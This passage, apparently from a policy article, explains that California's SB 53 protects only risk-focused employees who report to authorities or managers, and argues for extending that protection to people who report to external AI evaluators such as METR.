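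However, this protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. It applies when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with authority to deal with the problem. External evaluators are not on that list. An engineer at a Californian company who told METR about a hidden danger would have to rely on other whistleblower laws, which SB 53 leaves in place. Bommasani and colleagues recommended a legal safe harbour for outside evaluators, but SB 53 does not include one. Extending the protection to staff who report to evaluators would be a small amendment, and it would make voluntary tests more informative too.
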